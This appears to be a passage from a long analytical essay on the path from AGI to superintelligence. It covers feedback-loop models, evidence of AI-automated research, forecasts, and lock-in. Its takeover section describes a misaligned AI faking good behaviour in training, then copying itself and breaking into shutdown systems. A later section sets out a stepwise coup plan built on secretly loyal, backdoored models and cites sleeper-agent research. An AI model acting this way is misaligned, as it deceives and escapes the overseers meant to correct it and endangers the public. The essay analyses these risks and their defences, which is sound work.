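The model makes two strong assumptions. The first, that AI fully replaces human researchers, could make it overestimate the speed of research. If AI did 90% of the work instantly but people needed as long as ever for the other 10%, research could go at most ten times faster. The second, that computing power stays fixed, makes it underestimate the speed, because companies would keep buying chips. This assumption is meant to test whether software alone could sustain an explosion, and it makes most sense for a loop that runs faster than anyone can build factories.

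### What values do the parameters have?

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a common shortcut, which combines the two parameters into one number:

r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) ÷ (growth rate of research inputs)

In a steady state r equals λ/β, so r > 1 is equivalent to λ−β > 0. The loop keeps speeding up above this threshold and slows down below it.

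The economy-wide values in MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, 0.75 for λ and 2.4 for β, give an r of only 0.31, so the second doubling would take about three times as long as the first and the loop would stall almost at once. But those values describe technology as a whole, which improves by about 1% a year, and AI software has improved far faster.

For AI, the growth of algorithmic efficiency is easier to estimate than the growth of research inputs, partly because it is unclear which inputs to count. Genewein and colleagues cite studies that put efficiency growth at about threefold a year for image recognition and language, and a newer one that puts it at about sixfold. If the relevant input is computing power, and it grows about fourfold a year, as it has for the largest training runs, then r is about 0.8 with the threefold figure and 1.3 with the sixfold one. If the relevant input is the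 number of researchers, which has probably grown more slowly, r is higher. These calculations are rough, but they put the threshold well inside the range of reasonable guesses.

There is also reason to think such estimates are too high. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports experiments on algorithms from 2012 to 2023, in which new methods saved proportionally more computing power as models got larger. Some past progress in algorithms was therefore due to growing computers, and a loop on fixed chips would not get that part of the progress.

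Davidson illustrates the correction with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2025 with 10^25 operations. In 2026 it trains a better one with 3 × 10^25, and works out that the old methods would have needed 10^26 to match it, an efficiency gain of about 3.3. To remove the effect of scale, the company should test the 2026 methods with 10^25 operations, as in 2025. The old methods might need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that result, a gain of 2.5.

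Davidson guesses that companies already measure their progress every few months, so computing power has little time to grow between measurements, and concludes that the effect is small. That's reasonable if r is well above 1. In the invented example, however, the correction lowers r by about a quarter, which would turn an r of 1.2 into 0.9 and make progress slow down instead of accelerate. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the data that would settle the question. In the example, this would take an extra training run with a third of the computing power that went into the 2026 model, which is a substantial amount.

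The source of the efficiency gains also matters. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested small models trained on different combinations of the publicly known training recipe and the best public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or nearly twofold a year. This is well below the usual estimate of threefold a year, as one would expect with small models if new methods help mainly at large scale.

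The tests were tiny by the standards of AI companies and used only public recipes and data, so the ratio may not hold at the frontier. If it does, a million AI researchers devising new architectures would be working on the smaller source of progress. They could still filter text or write training exercises, which is also intellectual work, but they would find it harder to gather new facts about the world.

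### Four routes and what could block them

Self-improvement is only one of four routes to superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues discuss. Developers could also scale up the methods that produced AGI, using more chips and data. They could find a new paradigm, as different from today's models as today's models are from earlier software. Or superintelligence could emerge from a large collective of AI agents, none of which is superintelligent alone, much as a research institute knows and does more than any of its members. The routes can run in parallel, so blocking one might not extend the period much.

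The DeepMind researchers take several obstacles seriously:

- **Data.** Developers may run out of good human text. They may be able to replace it with data that models generate by acting in simulations or in the real world.
- **Money and energy.** Spending on computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade, which nobody can keep up indefinitely, and large data centres need large amounts of power.
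- **Diminishing returns.** Each equal step in ability may need ten times as much effective compute as the last. Exponential growth in computing would then give only steady progress.
- **Larger models.** More advanced systems may cost far more to run, which would limit the number of copies.
- **The paradigm itself.** Current methods might reach their natural limit by the end of the decade.

Most of these obstacles would slow scaling more than they would slow the search for a new paradigm, but a shortage of computing power for experiments would slow every route that depends on research. An AI researcher still has to train a model to see whether a promising idea works. If a company's chips can handle ten large tests a month, it gets ten results a month whether a thousand researchers propose them or a million. A million researchers could plan the tests better, but they would still spend most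 of their time waiting.

One answer is that better algorithms let experiments use less compute, so researchers can run more of them every year on the same chips. The evidence on scale weakens this answer. If many methods show their value only in large models, researchers can't identify the ones that work with small tests, and the size of a useful experiment grows with the size of the best model.

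OpenAI's data offer limited evidence that computing power is already scarce. The company says computing power limits research and may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink. On 7 August, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might have critical abilities in cyberattack, and OpenAI confined work on the model to more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power that researchers used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Use for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. Researchers had other experiments waiting for those chips, and in that situation adding researchers helps less than adding chips.

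Even if progress at the frontier halted, the world would keep changing. Suppose better hardware and algorithms only made existing abilities cheaper, by a factor of four a year. Genewein and colleagues calculate that a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. If progress stopped soon after AGI, the transition period would formally end in a stable halt, but most of the disruption would still be ahead.

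### The "normal technology" view

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the models above measure the wrong thing. They argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet. Such technologies change the world profoundly but over decades, because companies have to turn a method into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to rearrange themselves around them. When factories first bought electric motors, many put one where the steam engine had been. The large gains came decades later, after owners redesigned buildings and workflows so that each machine could have its own motor.

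Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to meet the same delays, and longer ones where mistakes are dangerous. Before a hospital lets an AI choose treatments, it needs evidence from patients rather than just a benchmark score, someone to take legal responsibility, and staff who know when to overrule the machine. More intelligence does little to shorten these steps, since the knowledge that matters comes from using the system in the real world.

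This is a persuasive account of AI's effects on hospitals, courts and most companies. It applies less to the time between AGI and superintelligence, because the feedback loop only requires AI companies to adopt AI quickly, and they have done so. At the start of 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August that researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at list prices, and by the autumn $2,400 worth. AI companies understand the technology, build their own tools and don't need a regulator's permission to let an agent edit their code.

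Slow adoption could still lengthen the period indirectly. Companies buy chips with money from investors and customers, and that money may run short if hospitals, banks and factories take twenty years to find uses for AI. If superintelligence arrives before AGI has finished spreading, as Alexander expects, society will have had less practice with AGI than the "normal technology" view seems to imply.

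### How much AI research do machines already do?

According to GovAI's paper, Anthropic reported that, as of August 2026, AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

Two points are too few to determine a curve. A straight line through them reaches 51% after another five months, and an S-shaped (logistic) curve reaches 92%. It also matters what the share counts, since a quarter of all tasks could be far less than a quarter of the hours or the value. If AI did 26% of the work instantly while people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. A company can do better by reorganising, for example by running many more of the analyses that AI has made quick, but the remaining 74% still limits the gain.

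According to the same paper, OpenAI's systems routinely complete research tasks that would take staff days. This figure comes from OpenAI's September report, which announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI also measured how long its agents ran. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour, whereas before June agents had worked fewer total hours than people. However, runtime measures input rather than results, since a night-long run adds the same amount to the total whether or not the agent solves the problem.

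OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task in researchers' sessions with agents would have taken a person, and to judge whether the agent had succeeded. It left out sessions with an unclear outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

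OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports that in October agents working unaided completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of those that involved complex code for serving models to users.

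These rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they could be misleading in either direction. As researchers come to trust their agents more, they give them harder problems, which lowers the rate. They also learn which problems are hopeless and stop handing those over, which raises it. The doubling since March is good evidence of progress, but 46% is not the share of OpenAI's research that AI can do.

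The largest gap is in high-level planning. OpenAI used a scheme from the research group Epoch AI to sort its agents' output into six types of work: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. All six grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the output. People still set the research priorities and choose which results to pursue. OpenAI notes that the jobs machines do worst will take up more and more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck.

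This is also relevant to Toby Ord's doubt that coding is what limits research. So far, the agents have sped up the parts of the work that Ord expected to be automated first. Whether they can choose good experiments matters more for the loop, and OpenAI's measurements barely test that.

### Is AI progress speeding up?

If automated research already mattered a great deal, models should be improving faster than before. This is hard to check, partly because the best models score close to 100% on many tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues evaluated public models for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Their paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), found that abilities relevant to AI research were rising fast while becoming harder to measure.

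OpenAI offered a measure that does not saturate in the same way. In November it published the pretraining loss of its models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and the loss shows how badly it predicts:

loss = average of −log p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. OpenAI tested 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training.

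In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If loss is measured with natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability a typical model gave to the right token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. Standard scaling laws would have suggested that the decline in loss would slow.

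The timing of this is consistent with the start of the intelligence explosion, because agents became much more useful to OpenAI's researchers during the same months. But a LessWrong user, gw (2026), proposed in *gw's Shortform* a more ordinary explanation that fits at least as well. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and fixed the problem in about March 2026. Greg Brockman described the model of that time as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then apply two years of human ideas to a larger stock of chips, and the loss would drop steeply without any help from AI agents.

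The shape of the curve supports this. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Part of the steepness after February therefore reflects how flat the line was before. Mowshowitz also reports Ord's concern that the shape is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI admits that its test sample is small, and it changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve, and the token change, made in 2024, could hardly cause a break in 2026. If gw is right, the steep fall should level off once OpenAI has used up its backlog, whereas it should continue or get steeper if AI researchers are driving it.

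Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve in response, notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write working code. For example, GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

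Such indexes combine many benchmarks into one scale, and they show a different history. On the best known, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the top score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. This was too early for AI agents to have done much of the research, and it roughly coincided with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, three of four measures showed a speed-up. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not focused on. So the 2024 acceleration seems to have come from a new training method that developers applied to some skills more than others.

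The indexes show no new break in 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's researchers suggested a reason in December, summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models differ in how well they use several tokens of output, for example to reason step by step. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, so it could improve greatly without an equal gain on long problems. This is a hypothesis, which METR has reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research. If it is right, the fall in loss overstates how much faster useful ability is growing.

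The strongest evidence that a loop has already started comes from Anthropic's models. METR estimated that their scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain but cited no decisive evidence.

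The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist disputes this in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. If reasoning training caused the first jump, it may have caused the second too, because Anthropic adopted it on a large scale later. A feedback loop on top of reasoning training should have made OpenAI speed up twice, but each company has sped up only once. Reasoning training seems the better explanation of the index scores for now. AI could still have helped by keeping progress going as other sources of improvement ran down, and nobody has measured how fast Anthropic would have moved without its agents.

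### Forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, revises its estimates every few months. Its first milestone is an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

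In the group's November update, all the authors say that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down a great deal. Before the update, the author with the shortest timeline gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If both happen on that schedule, the second will follow the first by less than a year, and the transition period will be at the short end of Alexander's range.

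Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. Nostalgebraist's argument calls this type of inference into question, so the forecast deserves less confidence than the forecasters' agreement might suggest. They also share models and data, and if the estimate they all rely on is wrong, they will all be wrong. However, their forecast doesn't require the loop to be strong already. The success rate of OpenAI's agents doubled in seven months, and if it kept rising at a similar pace, full automation would stop being hypothetical within a few years, even if agents had contributed little to the progress of 2026.

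The forecast about researchers is easier to defend than the one about beating experts at everything. Automated researchers would start the loop, but how long it lasted would still depend on λ−β, the speed of the first doubling and how many experiments the available chips could run. A company could have an excellent AI researcher in 2027 and still need five years to reach superintelligence. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. If it meets that target, how quickly its next few models arrive will be the first direct measurement of whether the doublings are getting shorter.

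## What could become permanent, and what can be left for later?

The transition matters far more if nobody can later undo its results. Past regimes have eventually fallen, and later generations have repaired at least some of the damage. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI could end this pattern, because it would let people build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

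*AGI and Lock-in* claims only that lock-in would be feasible and says little about how likely it is. A year earlier, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky (2021) had listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his case that this century could shape the very distant future, and admitted that no detailed technical report supported that part. *AGI and Lock-in* is the fullest attempt to supply such a report.

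A feature of the future becomes locked in when its previously uncertain long-run outcome becomes much more predictable. Human extinction would be one example, and a world in which every powerful group held values from the same narrow range would be another. Lock-in can also be good. Many people would welcome a permanent ban on weapons able to destroy civilisation, or a constitution that people could change only by a fair vote.

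### Why regimes fall, and what AGI would change

Finnveden and colleagues give four reasons governments have failed to last. Foreign powers invade, as the Allies did when they ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. Leaders age and die. New technology favours new values, as the printing press helped Protestantism. And soldiers or officials turn against the people they serve. A government that ruled the whole world would have no foreign powers to invade it, and AGI could weaken the other three causes.

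A written constitution records very little of what its founders thought, so later readers argue about what it means. An institution with AGI could instead preserve its founders' goals by storing an AI mind that had spent a long time learning exactly what they wanted. Whenever a new question came up, the institution would start a fresh copy, explain the situation and ask for a ruling.

Keeping the stored copy intact is the easy part. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A majority vote among three copies would be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and among five copies about 0.001%. If the copies were on different continents, the data would survive an earthquake or a fire.

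But a perfectly stored mind can still change once it starts to learn. People's values seem to be closely connected to their habits and beliefs, and if an AI's are too, new facts could shift them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could reset its systems often. It could also brief several copies on the same problem in different orders and compare their answers, and have less-informed copies supervise better-informed ones. It could forbid any subject that reliably made the copies disagree. In the extreme case, it would stop all philosophy or all technological progress.

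Loyal enforcers would matter even more. A dictator needs soldiers, police and administrators, and any of them might refuse an order. AI systems that shared the regime's goals would not refuse, retire or die. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the death of leaders was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues also cite, found that abolishing ageing would have kept the average dictator in power only about four years longer. If Sandberg is right, a ruler would gain much more from AI enforcers that can't defect than from an end to ageing.

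The remaining threat is rebellion by everyone else, which the regime could counter with surveillance. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight chips that together did roughly as much computing as a human brain, or more. Assigning that much to each of eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the size of the world economy. However, the price of computing has historically fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade. A decade of that would cut the bill to between $117 trillion and $2.3 trillion, and the lower figure is roughly what the world spends on its armed forces. A dominant regime could probably manage with much less, because it would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army or leaving for parts of space it didn't control.

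### How strong is the case for lock-in?

Finnveden and colleagues are confident that a regime could store information and suppress rebellion, but less sure that its AI systems would stay loyal. They argue, however, that the regime would need to solve only an easy version of the alignment problem. It could use systems no smarter than people and, with no competitors, spend as much time and money as it liked checking them.

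That is true of a regime that already dominates the world. A group still fighting for dominance can't spare the time and resources for slow, demanding checks, so it might have to take power with systems it doesn't fully understand. The argument is therefore a better explanation of how an established order could last than of how one would arise.

Majority voting corrects errors that occur independently in each copy, but copies of one model share the same flaws, so an argument or hack that corrupts one may corrupt them all. Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about how much control a regime would need, since a centralised world might be open to attacks that a divided one would survive.

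They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a regime could achieve it by letting everything stagnate. Over trillions of years, it might meet a stronger alien civilisation. Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, expects such competition in roughly a billion years and concludes that "forever just isn't at issue here". He may be right, but a tyranny that lasted even a million years would outlive every civilisation in history. The practical case for avoiding lock-in would be strong even if a regime could last only 500 years.

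*AGI and Lock-in* argues that if the world has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. At one chance in a thousand per year, the probability reaches 63% after a thousand years. But the chance need not stay fixed, and the argument gives no reason to expect lock-in during the transition in particular. MacAskill does expect a good deal of lock-in this century. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he estimates that the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, will fall by about a third by the century's end, mostly from causes other than extinction or AI takeover. The estimate is a judgement, not the output of a model, and in a shorter version, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he says he is "not very confident" that the events behind it will occur.

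Lock-in may also happen gradually. A ruler could first make a regime secure for a few decades, use those decades to make it secure for a few centuries, and decide only later which values to fix for good. This makes the early steps easier to take and harder for outsiders to recognise.

### Takeover by misaligned AI

A capable system with goals of its own could behave well in training because it expects more freedom afterwards. By the time it showed its real aims, it might have copied itself widely and broken into the systems meant to shut it down. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which just over half of those who answered gave at least a 10% chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. People might also lose influence gradually, by delegating one decision after another.

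A takeover by a misaligned AGI would need fewer mechanisms to become permanent than a human dictatorship would. The AGI would not have to preserve its own goals, because people would stay powerless even if its successors had different ones. Like its developers, the AGI would find it difficult to align its successors. That difficulty makes the world after a takeover harder to predict, but it does not make the takeover easier to reverse.

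### Seizure of power by a small group

Well-aligned AI creates a different danger, because someone has to decide whom it obeys. A coup has always needed people willing to carry it out, although some have succeeded with only a few battalions that kept the rest of the army from stepping in. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could allow one person to carry out a coup alone.

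Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI company will have about 10^23 operations per second of computing power by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI used computing power as efficiently as brains do, the company could run between a million and ten billion AI workers. Whoever controlled them could design weapons, plan strategy and break into computer networks without help from other people.

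The least familiar part of their argument concerns secretly loyal systems, which appear to serve their users while working for someone else. It could go like this:

1. A company replaces most of its researchers with AI systems that follow the chief executive's orders.
2. The chief executive tells them to give the next generation of models a hidden loyalty. No employee takes part, so nobody can report it.
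3. That generation helps to build its successors and passes the loyalty on.
4. The armed forces buy the successors, which pass the security tests, and put them in charge of robots and drones.
5. The robots carry out a coup.

Some evidence suggests that the second step is possible. In 2024 researchers trained "sleeper agents", models that hid a behaviour until they had the chance to act on it. But Davidson and colleagues point out that such a model might misbehave in only a few preset ways, whereas a secretly loyal model would have to serve its master flexibly in situations nobody had foreseen. In 2025 they judged that deceptive training was still basic, easy to discover and so laborious that an insider would struggle to do it to a prominent model without colleagues noticing.

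Colleagues provide less protection as AI takes over their work. By Anthropic's figures, people were still closely involved in most of its research in August 2026. If AI did nearly all of that research with little supervision, one person's orders might be enough to give a model a hidden loyalty. The first step would still be the hardest, because honest models could notice and object. After that, the AI systems doing the company's research would help hide the loyalty.

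Detection will also improve. Auditors can try millions of inputs, study a model's internal activity and search its training data for signs of tampering. This could work even against a sophisticated plot, but only if the auditors have good enough AI of their own and the company lets them see the data. A company with a long lead over everyone else might deny auditors both the AI and the data.

A coup with openly loyal AI seems more likely than one with secretly loyal AI, because its preparation can look legitimate. In an international crisis, for example, the army might urgently need robot soldiers, and the president might argue that they must obey the commander-in-chief. Developers might then train them to obey both the president and the law without settling which comes first. The president could defend this arrangement on television and many voters would agree, whereas no chief executive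 could publicly defend a hidden loyalty. But judges, legislators and officers would also know about the arrangement and could object before the robots arrived.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think the danger of a human takeover comes before the danger of an AI takeover, since AI would find it easier to seize a country with the help of people who already had money and office. A human takeover could also lead to an AI takeover, because someone who uses AI to overthrow a government has to give it great power while pushing aside the people who could keep it in check. A reader of *AI-enabled coups*, the report's LessWrong version, noted that a misaligned system could then keep the power for itself. So measures against coups, such as having several independent companies supply an army's AI, also offer some protection against an AI takeover.

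A coup in one country need not be permanent, because other countries could still resist it. It is much more dangerous if that country is so far ahead in AI that it can dominate the others.

### Early claims on scarce resources

A country could also gain a permanent advantage without attacking anyone. Russia's territory grew about fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours, and modern Russia still benefits from most of that land. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that the leader in AI could similarly gain lasting control of minerals, sites for power plants and eventually space.

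They use a toy example to show how a small lead could grow. In an economy of size e^t, which grows at a constant rate, a country that is one unit of time ahead is always about 2.7 times as large as its rival. Now suppose that growth keeps accelerating, so that the economy has size e^(t²). The ratio between the two countries becomes

e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1)

which is about 20 when t = 1 and about 150 when t = 2. Both countries follow exactly the same path, and the rival never gets poorer, yet it quickly becomes insignificant by comparison.

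Space would raise the stakes because it holds far more resources than Earth. Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's energy, and ten billion galaxies may be within reach. The minimum energy needed to launch a one-kilogram probe towards each of them at 99% of the speed of light is less than the Sun gives off in a minute. Later probes could hardly overtake the first ones. Settlers could also surround a star with dust, which would destroy anything arriving at that speed, so whoever came first might hold the star indefinitely.

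Much of this is speculative. The energy figure covers acceleration alone, and nobody knows how to pack the beginnings of a civilisation into a kilogram of machinery. MacAskill and Moorhouse also say they know of no standard analysis of whether defenders would have the advantage in a conflict between stars. The argument about the Solar System is more solid, since it assumes only cheaper rockets and good robots. But possession there is not obviously permanent. Other countries could challenge a claim on the Moon as long as they were strong enough, so whether the claim lasted would depend on the size of the leader's advantage.

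### A test for what can wait

A sceptic could accept all of this and still see no reason to work on most of it now. Our rules for asteroid mining will not matter if superintelligence turns out badly misaligned, and an aligned superintelligence can write better rules than we can. The sceptic would conclude that people should work on alignment and leave everything else for later.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that this is right for some problems. Their test for the others comes down to three questions:

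- Will the problem arise before aligned superintelligence can help with it?
- Will a good opportunity to deal with it close before then?
- Could early work change when the help comes, who gets it or how they use it?

If the answer to all three is no, the problem can wait. Any yes is a reason to start some of the work now.

Opportunities can close for several reasons. Treaties take years to negotiate, and early rules often set precedents. The most interesting reason is that people bargain differently before they know who will win. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of winning the race to superintelligence and controlling everything. It could instead sign a treaty that guarantees it 20% of the world's resources. The average share is the same, but the first 20% of a vast fortune is worth much more than the last 20%. If value rises with the square root of resources, the guarantee is worth 0.45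 and the gamble 0.20. Once the race is over, the winner can only lose by sharing, so the time for such a deal is beforehand. (The winner would also have a motive to break it, and the example doesn't say who could stop them.)

The third question is partly about the character of AI advisers and partly about who can use them. Advisers that flatter politicians and help them keep office would lead to a different future from advisers that challenge them. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that British and American civil servants in sensitive posts could not easily use the best models available to the public. If that were still true at a critical moment, the people making the decision might not get the best advice available.

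**Curing a disease** is the best candidate for waiting, because a delay doesn't make the disease harder to cure later. If AI soon gets much better at finding drugs, a laboratory that searches without it today will make a difference only until then. Suppose AI would find a treatment in 2032. A project that would have found the same drug in 2036 adds nothing, while one that succeeds in 2029 gives patients three extra years of treatment. That could save people who would otherwise die before 2032, so there is still reason to keep laboratories open.

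Even here, some preparation can't wait. Researchers can collect data to train medical AI, and regulators can shorten delays that have nothing to do with science. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the American drug regulator met to consider Pfizer's vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that such meetings required at least 15 days' notice, a rule that better AI would not have changed.

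**Property in space** is mostly a problem for the distant future, but the opportunity to set the rules may come much earlier. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that countries were likely to make major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and that the previous important one had lasted almost 60 years nearly unchanged. They based the forecast mostly on personal correspondence with senior international civil servants, so it deserves some caution.

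Even if the forecast is right, diplomats can leave dividing up the galaxy for later, as long as they agree now to do so. They could agree that nobody will send settlement probes beyond the Solar System without wide international approval, and that limits on claiming resources will take effect once the space economy reaches, say, 1% of the size of Earth's. Countries would give up almost nothing by agreeing to this today, because nobody can currently do what it forbids. A dominant power could still ignore the treaty, but a clear breach would give other countries a reason to act together while they still could.

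**The standing of digital minds** is harder. Nobody knows which AI systems, if any, are conscious. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect companies to build huge numbers of them before anyone finds out, so if some can suffer, the harm will come before any help. Superintelligence might eventually work out which systems are conscious, but its answer could depend on how its makers had trained it. Companies that sell AI companions have a reason to make them seem to have feelings, while companies that sell AI workers have a reason to train them to deny having any. If a later model from the same company were asked whether its predecessors were conscious, its answer might only reflect what the company had reason to train it to say.

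Giving AI systems too many rights could also be a permanent mistake. If each running copy of an AI had a vote, the systems that copied themselves fastest would win every election, and people might never be able to vote to change the rule. Rights to own property and make contracts could give AI systems a peaceful way to get what they want, but would also give them legitimate power. It makes sense to begin with protections that people can later withdraw. The options MacAskill and Moorhouse raise include requiring that a sentient system be able to say accurately what it wants, refuse a task for good reason and ask to leave its situation. Political rights can wait until someone understands these systems' minds.

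**Limits on military AI** are the most urgent to settle. Armies will use autonomous weapons long before superintelligence arrives, and governments were already shaping international norms for them in 2025. These weapons could be dangerous without being highly intelligent. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that ten billion drones the size of a large beetle, more than one for every person alive, would take up about 160,000 cubic metres. They would fit in a large aircraft hangar, which holds about 260,000.

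A loyal robot army could also determine who controls superintelligence, and a leader who had used one to take power would be unlikely to seek advice on giving it back. Davidson and colleagues therefore want rules in place by the time AI can meaningfully assist a coup, including a rule that no single person may direct enough military AI to carry out a coup. Detailed limits on weapons that don't exist yet can come later.

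The test is limited because aligned superintelligence can only solve the problems we leave to it if it is eventually built. That may never happen if progress comes to a lasting halt just after AGI, whether on its own or because governments impose one. This risk is much more serious for a disease that is killing people now than for a question about distant galaxies.

### The long reflection

If early choices may be permanent, one answer is to put off as many of them as possible. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) imagines three phases for humanity. It would first reduce existential risk, the risk of extinction or other permanent ruin, to a low level and keep it there. Then it would hold a "long reflection" on what is worth achieving. It would wait until after that reflection to take bold steps that might permanently settle the future, such as redesigning human biology. Ord suggests centuries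 or more for the reflection, and MacAskill has suggested perhaps a million years.

In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021), Robin Hanson argues that a few rules could not prevent irreversible change, because it comes from countless small choices about work, family, technology and belief. Within a few decades, these add up to changes that would be impractical to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war. He thinks it would in practice take a world government, whose concentrated power could itself lock in bad values.

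He also doubts that the reflection would end. People raised in an unchanging world devoted to discussion would come to think it ideal, and if ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block the decision forever. Felix Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, had already asked why a civilisation that managed ten thousand years of collective philosophy would ever want to stop. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that limits on physical progress could also make people worse at moral reasoning, which the reflection depends on.

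Ord had already warned that running the world as one big country could increase existential risk. He preferred the "bare minimum" of international constraints needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. Hanson accepts that it might be possible to slow change in a few areas for a limited time.

The strength of Hanson's objection therefore depends on what the constraints cover. It is weak against a ban on interstellar launches, which would be so rare and conspicuous that a handful of states could watch for them without knowing what anybody does at home. But any well-equipped clinic might be able to make genetic changes to people, so a ban on those that lasted centuries would need inspectors everywhere, and here the objection is strong. A narrow list of prohibitions would also let culture, technology and values keep changing, so it would not give humanity the settled period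 of thought that the long reflection is meant to provide.

An expiry date would partly address the fear that a ban on interstellar settlement would never end. *Better Futures*, a series of essays that Forethought published in 2025, includes "explicitly temporary commitments" among the ways to keep options open. If the ban expired after 30 years unless most countries renewed it, a small group could not keep it in force alone, but such a group might be able to block the renewal and start launching. Negotiators would have to decide whether they were more worried about the ban lasting too long or ending too soon.

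The order of the phases is also a difficulty. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* notes that making humanity safe may itself require irreversible decisions of the kind the reflection was supposed to consider. For instance, a global system for preventing dangerous AI would be hard to dismantle once every country relied on it. People would therefore have to do some of their reflecting while they were still in danger.

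In January 2026 MacAskill proposed a looser goal, "viatopia" ("by way of this place"), in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* A viatopia is a stage on the way to a very good future, and people can aim for it without agreeing on what that future is. MacAskill thinks it would probably have very little existential risk, room for many moral views, many futures still open, and careful ways of making major decisions.

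This is a better goal for the transition period than the long reflection, because a society can approach it gradually and doesn't have to stop changing. It is also vaguer, so people who disagree about the best future will disagree about whether they are on the way to it, and each side could describe its own programme as keeping options open.

Hanson's objection applies to viatopia too, in a milder form. If one country began to settle other stars on its own authority, someone would have to be able to stop it. A group of roughly equal powers could do this without a world government, by watching for launches and threatening joint sanctions, but only while no member was strong enough to defy the rest.

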